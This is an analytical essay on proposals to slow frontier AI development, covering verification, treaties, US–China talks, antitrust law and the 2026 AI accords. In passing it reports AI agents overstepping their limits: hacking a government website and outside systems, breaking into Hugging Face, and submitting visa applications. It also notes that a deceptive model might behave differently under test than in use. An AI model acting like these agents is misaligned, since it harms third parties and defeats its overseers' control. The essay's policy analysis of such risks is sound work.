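Outsiders can see some of what AI agents do on other people's computers. Transluce, an independent evaluator, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, though Condon notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Outsiders can also see whether a company has released a model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that on September 28 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Anyone could check that the model wasn't available, but that didn't show whether OpenAI was training its successor.

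### Why Amodei wants a limit and his critics want more

Amodei rejects a pause because he worries about authoritarian states, expects great benefits from AI, especially in medicine, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company can improve the whole industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

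That influence is strongest for the company in front, and Anthropic could lose its place during a long wait. Parekh reports that Amodei said six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This explains why Amodei would want 90 days in a law that binds every frontier company, but only 14 days for Anthropic alone.

Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) thinks a 14-day wait before each new generation of AI is nowhere near enough. If six more generations remained before humans lost control, the waits would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

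In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the assumption that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best current practice is badly inadequate for superintelligence. By staying in front, Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that leading accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly.

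Lifland supports the waiting period and considers even 14 days useful practice, but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This preference partly reflects a disagreement about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, and waiting 90 days per model is a poor way to gain that much time.

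Among the measures short of a pause, Lifland favours a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance without knowing which model had suggested an idea or when training had finished. The inspector would still have to separate research from customer work on the same chips. A cap would also do little to stop the half of innovations that needed fewer than eight chips.

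## The questions a forum would have to settle

Research compute is easy to count, but a cap on it lets small experiments through. A waiting period applies to the activity people worry about, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. Better equipment won't settle which fault is more acceptable. All four designs leave choices like this to whoever adopts them.

| Design | What it settles | What it leaves open |
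|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The limits, the inspections and the penalties | What ends the halt, and who rules on a charge against the United States or China |
| Data-centre equipment | How to check a rule that software can test | Which rule to check, and how many false alarms to accept |
| Inspectors and evaluators | Who may look inside a company | What counts as a breach, and who can act on a finding |
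| Speed limit | How long a company waits | Which models count as new, which uses count as research, and whether China takes part |

The companies that called for pacing haven't filled these gaps. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry would have to agree on what "paced" development is and how to check it. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles, bind the companies that refuse, and eventually extend the arrangement to other countries.

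### What to limit, and who can change the number

A forum would have to settle what to limit, and proposals differ. MIRI would limit the compute in a training run, and the AI Futures Project would limit the compute a company uses for research. OpenAI has proposed limits on capability, and Amodei's speed limit restricts time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear, but the group prefers to cap compute, which an inspector can count.

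A limit on capability would most directly address what people fear, but nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and a developer may be able to hide them afterwards. A limit on compute is clear, but better methods let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so someone has to keep lowering it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to respond to AI, and a legislature that had to pass every change would usually be late. MIRI's draft instead has a technical body make the changes, subject to American and Chinese vetoes.

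The agreement could instead include a schedule for lowering the cap. A threefold cut every year would match MIRI's estimate of how fast algorithms improve, though that estimate may be wrong. If algorithms improved fourfold a year, the cap would be about 2.4 times too loose after three years, and if they improved only twofold, it would be about 3.4 times too strict. Both errors are small compared with leaving the cap unchanged, which would make it 27 times too loose over the same period at the estimated rate.

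### Which developers and sites to cover

A forum would have to decide whom the rules cover. Amodei's proposed law would bind frontier companies, while MIRI's draft would cover anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Narrow coverage costs less to enforce and spares universities and hobbyists, but it fails if a developer outside the rules catches up. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major developer defected, the world would face almost as much risk as before. A rule based on chips would cover a newcomer that a list of company names missed.

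Governments may also want to exempt their own military and intelligence laboratories. This would make an agreement easier to sign, but governments would find it much harder to trust, because each side would have to treat the other's exempt laboratories as possible sites of secret projects.

### How many mistakes, and how much delay

In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, five of them cheating, a site that the first method flags has only about an 18% chance of being guilty. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flags it, the chance rises to about 91%. Whether 18% is enough to act on depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the site is guilty, B the cost of ignoring a real breach and A the cost of accusing an innocent party. Acting is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as

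p > A / (A + B)

A government that thinks a missed breach is nine times as bad as a false accusation should act when the probability of a breach reaches 10%, while one that thinks they are equally bad should wait for 50%. The two could agree that an alarm has an 18% chance of being a real breach and still disagree about what to do. Engineers can measure that probability, but how bad each error would be depends on what each government fears, so the parties would need to agree on a threshold before the first alarm.

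The tolerable delay before an inspection depends on how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could take about six days to enter a site after the first question, even if the Council agreed at once, because the accused would have five days to answer and one to admit them. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the training cap of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, too soon for inspectors to prevent that breach. The same site would need 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If models only become dangerous at that level, inspectors have about 110 days to become suspicious. A low cap therefore allows more time for detection, and negotiators who raised it to spare the industry would need faster inspections to compensate.

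### Access, and the research that stays legal

How much access inspectors need depends on the rule they are checking. Chip counts, meters and recorders might be enough to verify a cap on compute, but verifying a promise to take adequate time over safety requires someone who can read a company's messages. Inspectors need enough access to give a rival reason to believe the result, but too much would let the rival learn methods that it could use if the agreement collapsed. The parties could start with meters and let inspectors read code only at sites that set off an alarm, but meters would not detect a company rushing its safety work.

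A slowdown would also be a waste if safety researchers had to stop. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety tests, and Anthropic lets its safety and security teams use a new model during the wait. But safety work often improves capabilities too. Training on human feedback, for example, makes models better at doing what people intend, and so much more useful as products.

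A forum could ask a panel to approve safety projects one at a time, which would be slow. It could instead reserve a fixed share of compute for safety, which would tempt companies to relabel other work as safety work. Under either approach, requiring companies to share their safety results with every party would make relabelling less attractive.

### What starts the limit

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, and MIRI's draft would impose its cap as soon as the treaty took effect. Amodei's speed limit would start again with every significantly better model. He would also let the government use a defined administrative process to block a company from training or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports that power but expects contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

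OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. An incident is hard to dispute as grounds for a pause, but it may come too late. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

A capability threshold could take effect before anything goes wrong. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, so people can at least partly measure how close AI is to such a threshold. People may still disagree about whether a model has crossed it, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's July models.

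An agreement could name several triggers and start the limit when any one of them occurred. This would make it harder for a company to avoid the limit by manipulating a single measure, but the limit would also start more often when it was not needed.

### What ends it

A forum would have to decide whether a limit stays until both powers agree to lift it, which lets either keep it in force for decades, or lapses unless both renew it, which lets either end it. MIRI's draft takes the first approach because MIRI fears lifting the halt too early far more than lifting it too late. Amodei gives more weight to the harm from delay. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

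Tests can provide some of the evidence for lifting a limit, but less than people may hope. If a model completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tasks, that bound is one in a thousand, so a model that handled a million tasks a day could still fail seriously up to about a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which evaluators can't guarantee if the model is deceptive.

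For that reason, MIRI also suggests asking for a several-year record of solved problems in alignment research. Deciding how small the remaining risk must be is a judgment about other people's lives, which researchers have no special authority to make.

### Who judges, and what follows a breach

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A domestic regulator would at least be accountable to someone outside the industry. MIRI's Executive Council would judge whether the two powers were complying, but each member could block a finding against itself.

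Others want a body that no company or great power controls. The Toda Peace Institute wants an institution whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. This institution would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, with the United Nations working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Both bodies could have legitimacy that a bilateral council lacks, but they would have no way to make the United States or China comply.

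A more modest option is to have inspectors publish what happened and a small panel decide whether it broke the agreement. In ordinary international arbitration, each side often names one member and they agree on a neutral third. Separating inspection from judgment would remove the veto over findings, although the powers might refuse to join on those terms.

Penalties also have to fit the party. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company expects to gain. If a company expects to make $10 billion by cheating and thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion. No plausible fine would stop a state that expected cheating to make it the dominant military power. The other side could credibly threaten to resume development, since it would want to do so anyway, but carrying out the threat would end the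 slowdown. Smaller penalties before that point, such as extra inspections and then the loss of some chips, would give a party a chance to return to compliance.

### Who pays, and who else has a say

Donors pay for much of today's independent evaluation. Companies could pay instead, but an evaluator that depends on the company it judges has a reason to be lenient. A levy on chips would avoid this conflict of interest if a public body collected the money and chose the evaluators. A 1% levy on a million H100s, at about $31,000 each, would raise around $310 million, more than four times the commitments METR raised in the six months to August.

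The larger loss would come from delays to medicines, services and profits, and countries without frontier companies would bear part of it. The Toda Peace Institute wants a UN General Assembly process on verification, in which the countries most endangered by biological and cyber threats would lead work on testing standards. Under MIRI's draft, countries that join would have the right to buy chips but no guaranteed seat on the Council. If countries without frontier companies get too little, some may stay out, and a developer could choose one of them for an undeclared data centre.

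### A ladder of agreements with China

Possible agreements with China range from narrow bans, through shared testing and a speed limit, to a full pause. In a September television interview, Amodei conceded only that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty banning the use of AI to make bioterrorism weapons, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but nobody can yet meet that condition.

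| Agreement | What a cheat would gain | What the other side would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban, such as no AI help for bioterrorists | Little, if neither government wants the result | Published safeguards, and tests of models that anyone can use |
| Shared testing | A better reputation than its model deserves | Proof that the tested model is the one in use and isn't hiding abilities |
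| Speed limit | A few months' advantage | Records from inside each company of which model did which research |
| Full pause | A possibly decisive lead while everyone else stands still | Strong evidence that no large site is hidden, as well as checks at declared ones |

At a declared site, a pause is easier to check than a limit on the pace of development, because inspectors can tell more easily whether a data centre has stopped all large jobs than whether it is using the wrong model. A pause still requires stronger proof overall, because a secret project at a hidden site can overtake everyone else once they have stopped.

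Even the least ambitious agreements are contested. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls the idea of an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI might have more potential in the nuclear field than in others. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent in November 2024 by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But ordinary nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

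Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, and thinks the American debate is stuck between people who want full treaties and people who see no point in talking. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted American officials to raise loss of control and pacing directly at talks in September, though it expected no treaty. Small agreements would create contacts and habits that a larger one needs. But they would be little evidence of whether the larger one would hold, because a party that keeps a promise it has no reason to break hasn't shown what it would do if it could gain by breaking one.

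### Would a domestic slowdown be enough?

Amodei wrote in September that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states. Some arithmetic shows how tight that limit is. Let L be the American lead, measured in years of progress, and suppose American companies work at a fraction s of full speed while Chinese companies work at full speed. The gap closes by 1 − s years of progress each year, so China draws level after L / (1 − s) years. By then the American companies have fallen behind their original schedule by

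(1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L

A mild American slowdown and a severe one would set American progress back by the same amount by the time China caught up, and that amount equals the American lead. MIRI's 2025 estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months therefore implies a lead of about six months. At half speed, American companies would take a year to make six months of progress, and by then China would have caught up.

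The United States could slow down for longer if China slowed too. If Chinese companies worked at 80% of full speed and American ones at 50%, China would take 20 months to catch up, and the American delay would grow to ten months. Amodei would slow China by withholding chips and chip-making equipment, improving security, and cracking down on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would itself slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit.

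The strongest argument for Amodei's approach is that the United States can begin without Beijing's permission, and that a lead extended to a year or two might give researchers the time he thinks they need. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would suffice from how little of the November essay is about international coordination, but Amodei hasn't said so outright.

Lifland expects safety research to take many years, even with AI's help. He thinks the American lead is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. He favours an early pause, which would also show China that the United States is serious. The talks would aim for something like the group's Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

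The weakness of that plan is that it leaves little time to negotiate. If the US has a six-month lead and pauses fully, it has six months to reach an agreement, whereas the first US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms took two and a half years. Lifland would resume development if China seemed determined to race, but American negotiators might struggle to tell whether China was determined to race or just bargaining hard.

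The two sides disagree less about where to begin than about whether the United States could safely stop at domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project's published Plan A scenario puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now says it may be better to start at home and expand. Whether the United States could safely stop there depends mostly on how long alignment research will take.

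### Export controls and China's position

China's government has rejected the proposal. After Amodei's September essay, its foreign ministry dismissed his call for pacing as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think this is partly because Beijing fiercely opposes American containment of China's economy, and that it may change its mind if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments are talking, however. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Xi visited the White House later that month with AI on the agenda. The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

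Chinese experts have also followed the argument about self-improving AI. The Fudan University commentary that questioned Anthropic's timing in June described the risk that AI could improve faster than governance systems can respond, leaving governments little chance to intervene.

Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China while the talks go on. In testimony to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little compute, which makes it harder for them to keep up. If that is right, export controls lengthen the US lead, and the United States could slow down for longer without losing it.

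Critics answer that the same controls make a deal less likely. Shultz argues that Amodei's recommendations inflame tensions with the country the United States most needs to work with on AI safety. Controls can also weaken verification, because they give buyers a reason to turn to smugglers, and smuggled chips are much harder to count than chips Nvidia sells openly to Chinese companies.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, treats trade restrictions as leverage. Salib argues that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual deal. The threat gives China a reason to sign only if the United States would leave trade alone once it did, so a promise to keep controls in place whatever happens gives China nothing to bargain for.

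Salib's claim about second place also affects what the parties should limit. Equal waiting times would tend to preserve the American lead, because both sides would slow down from their current positions. A fixed ceiling on capability or training compute would let China catch up, because neither side could go beyond it. Beijing would presumably prefer the ceiling. Amodei would find the ceiling much harder to accept, because he wants to keep the American lead.

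### May rivals agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei thought competitors would need a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

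*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs' theory is that coordination may have harmed paying subscribers. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

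Good motives may not protect the companies much under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Altman's position is strongest for sharing incident reports and safety methods, which doesn't restrict what anyone sells. It is much weaker for a joint promise to improve products more slowly, so Amodei's caution about such a promise seems justified.

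AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration has dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The objection is reasonable, because leading companies that may legally agree on the pace of progress can also protect themselves from newcomers.

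Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that an American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where they have nobody to ask for one. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over cleaner diesel technology.

A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of this, since rivals wouldn't need to agree among themselves. US antitrust law generally lets companies lobby together for such a law. Until one passes, government officials could chair the safety talks, publish the minutes and keep prices, customers and release dates off the agenda.

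### What evidence could answer, and who would decide the rest

A forum of companies, researchers and civil society could commission most of the studies in the second column below, but only a body with the power to make binding decisions could make the choices in the third.

| Question | What evidence could show | What remains a choice | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How quickly each measure drifts away from real capability | How much drift to accept | A technical body, within a range that governments set |
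| Whom to cover | The smallest site that could do dangerous work | The burden on small users, and any military exemption | Legislatures, and heads of government for military sites |
| Errors and delay | Error rates when skilled attackers try to cheat | The price of a false accusation against that of a missed breach | The parties, in the text of the agreement |
| Access | What each log or meter reveals | Which secrets to put at risk | Governments, after hearing the companies |
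| Permitted research | Whether a safety method also raises capability | How large a gain to tolerate | A scientific panel under the regulator |
| Starting and ending | What a model can do and how often it fails | How much risk to accept, and for what benefit | A national regulator at home, a treaty council abroad |
| Judging and punishing | What the accused did | Who has the last word, and whether to use force | Treaty negotiators, then national governments |
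| Costs and benefits | What checks and delays cost, and whom they affect | Who pays and who gets a vote | Legislatures, and a UN process for countries outside the negotiation |
| Competition law | Whether cooperation raises prices or shuts out rivals | Whether safety justifies an exemption | Congress, the courts and European regulators |

In the United States, few of the bodies in the last column seem ready to act. Leicht and Singer wrote in September that Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

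## The AI accords and declarations of 2026

Washington has done little about the pace of AI development. Governments and companies signed several agreements on AI in 2026, but none limits how fast anyone may develop it. The United Nations held its first global meeting on governing AI in July and appointed a scientific panel. In September, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris.

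The table below applies the four tests of binding to the 2026 accords and declarations. It also includes two earlier sets of promises, because enough time has passed to see what companies did after signing them.

| Agreement | Written duty? | Outside check? | Cost of a breach? | Changed conduct? | Limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Vague at first, clearer since December | An auditor the company hires | No set penalty | Too early to tell | No |
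| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Only to set up the channel | None announced | None announced | Too early to tell | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Loose | Tests of models "where appropriate" | None known | Too early to tell | No |
| UN dialogue and panel, 2026 | None | The panel studies AI, not compliance | None | No sign yet | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly loose | Only by outside researchers | Bad publicity | Partly | No |
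| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, with one deadline | Only by outsiders reading public documents | Bad publicity | Partly | Only beyond a risk level each company sets |

### The White House Accord

The idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea grew out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the state dinner for Xi. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. On September 29 Trump signed the accord with Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

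"Super intelligence" here is just Trump's name for AI, not what MIRI means by the word. He told federal agencies to use the name on the same day.

The accord's text fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

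Listed companies use much the same structure for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But accounting rules define what a financial auditor measures, and since 2002 a US regulator has inspected the auditors. AI auditors under the accord have no common standard yet and no inspector.

As signed, the accord had no dates, so a company that had done nothing by November would have missed no deadline. On December 3 the six companies agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

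| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

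These dates make the duties much clearer, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. The last promise is weaker because a company only "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have any standards, so an auditor who started at once might have little to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The standards are also internal to each company, so six auditors could measure six different things. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which might eventually solve this.

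The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board committee. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could find it harder to ignore a board committee with its own auditor. But rivals would still need OpenAI or the government to publish the report before they could check whether OpenAI had kept its word.

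### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties. Pressure comes mainly from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it.

The task force took its first "action" in response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It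 is unclear what the force could do to a company that did not report an incident.

The FTC chairman's role may matter more than the moral language. US law lets the FTC act against companies that deceive consumers, and the agency has long used that power against businesses that broke their own privacy policies. A company that falsely told the public it had hired an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk. The FTC would have a much harder case against a company whose controls were poor, because the accord doesn't define good ones. The agency would also have to be willing to bring a case under a president who has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

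It will be difficult to tell whether the accord changed anything, because the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic, for example, has had METR's evaluators in its offices since October, so it may be able to meet the auditor deadline without doing anything new. A signer that had no such arrangement would be a better test.

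The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could meet all five deadlines while training models as fast as its chips allow. Altman said on the day of the signing, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," but OpenAI chose to do this, and the accord doesn't require it of any company. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI's growth.

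The signers and their allies disagree about what comes next. Amodei called the accord "a start" and said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as largely done. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

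The accord is a narrow forum. One of the companies it covers drafted it, and the White House named only officials and company representatives as participants in the December meeting. The accord gives no role to researchers, civil society groups or other governments.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On November 9 France brought together a wider group to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The similarly named Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2018, concerns hacking and other online threats.

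*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) describes two main promises in the Paris Call. Signers would have outsiders test models "where appropriate", and they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The words "where appropriate" greatly weaken the first promise, because a company that skips a test can say the test wasn't appropriate. Unless someone else has the right to decide that, nobody can show that the company broke its word. The promise about alerts is better because most people would recognise a breach if a signer's agents broke into another company's systems and the signer told no one. Alerts could also provide some of the evidence needed to decide when a limit in a future agreement should start.

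The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to build a slowdown on it. OpenAI and Anthropic joined both the Call and the White House Accord, while Microsoft joined only the Call, and Google and Meta joined only the Accord. A company comparing its rivals' promises would therefore be comparing different texts, neither of which mentions a speed of development.

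### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The UN can bring in nearly everyone, but the two AI bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, are restricted to non-military matters. This excludes military laboratories, which each great power would most suspect the other of hiding.

The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, where companies, researchers and civil society groups may also speak. None of the participants can decide anything there. The co-chairs write a summary of the meeting, so governments don't have to negotiate or vote on a text.

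The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They report once a year on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits, and the Assembly asked them to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could report how fast models are improving, but recommending a cap on training would go beyond their mandate. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

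The first dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" the future. The term refers to letting a model write software and barely looking at the result. According to a Brookings briefing later that month, the summer's AI summits were a sign of a widening divide between the United States and China.

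On November 23 Guterres went further and called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The other agreements of 2026 mostly lack such oversight. But a Secretary-General can only ask countries to act, and Guterres leaves office on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for most of that year.

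At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Common Dreams. The United States still endorsed the summit's closing declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including China, signed the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments. The G20 countries, including the United States and China, later endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US-backed text that encourages governments not to create new AI regulators. The two countries can evidently endorse the same text when it commits neither to anything difficult.

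The strongest argument for the UN track is that a scientific panel can prepare the ground for a treaty. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, adopted a framework treaty in 1992 and agreed the first binding emission targets in 1997. Something similar could happen with AI, and negotiators would benefit from an account of the evidence that neither the US government nor a company had written. But nine years is a very long time in AI development, and the climate targets didn't bind the United States, which never ratified them.

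### The US–China incident channel

During Xi's visit in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Rugaber and colleagues report. If an AI agent from an American company got into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing could use the channel to ask whether it was an attack, and Washington could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated.

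The hotline's announced purpose doesn't cover AI development. A secret training run that goes well isn't an incident, so neither side would have reason to report it. A hotline also gives nobody the right to visit a data centre or see a log, and it can't show whether the other side's answers are true.

A duty to report AI incidents could be added, following a Cold War precedent. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, was only a means of communication, but in 1971 each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar duty for AI would need a definition of an incident, and perhaps a time limit for reporting one.

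A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined. Nothing prevented China from declining, and the new channel could fail in the same way when it is most needed.

It could still be a useful part of a slowdown agreement. Disputes under MIRI's draft treaty begin with a request for an explanation, and officials who already knew each other from handling incidents would probably find that exchange easier. But Trump showed little interest in building on it. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said about five days after the visit.

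### What companies did with their earlier promises

The agreements of 2026 are too new for anyone to know how well the signers will keep them. The best available evidence is how well many of the same companies have kept the promises they made in 2023 and 2024.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have both employees and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a model. None of the commitments limited how fast the companies could develop AI. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

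In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric that gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

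A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because the study could count only what companies had made public, and some may keep quiet about security on purpose. A high score can also mislead, since a company can describe a control that works badly. The scores do show that, two years after the promises, outsiders couldn't confirm that the average company had done much more than half of what it promised. In an agreement among rivals, being unable to confirm compliance is nearly as bad as a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they meet each commitment in enough detail for others to verify it.

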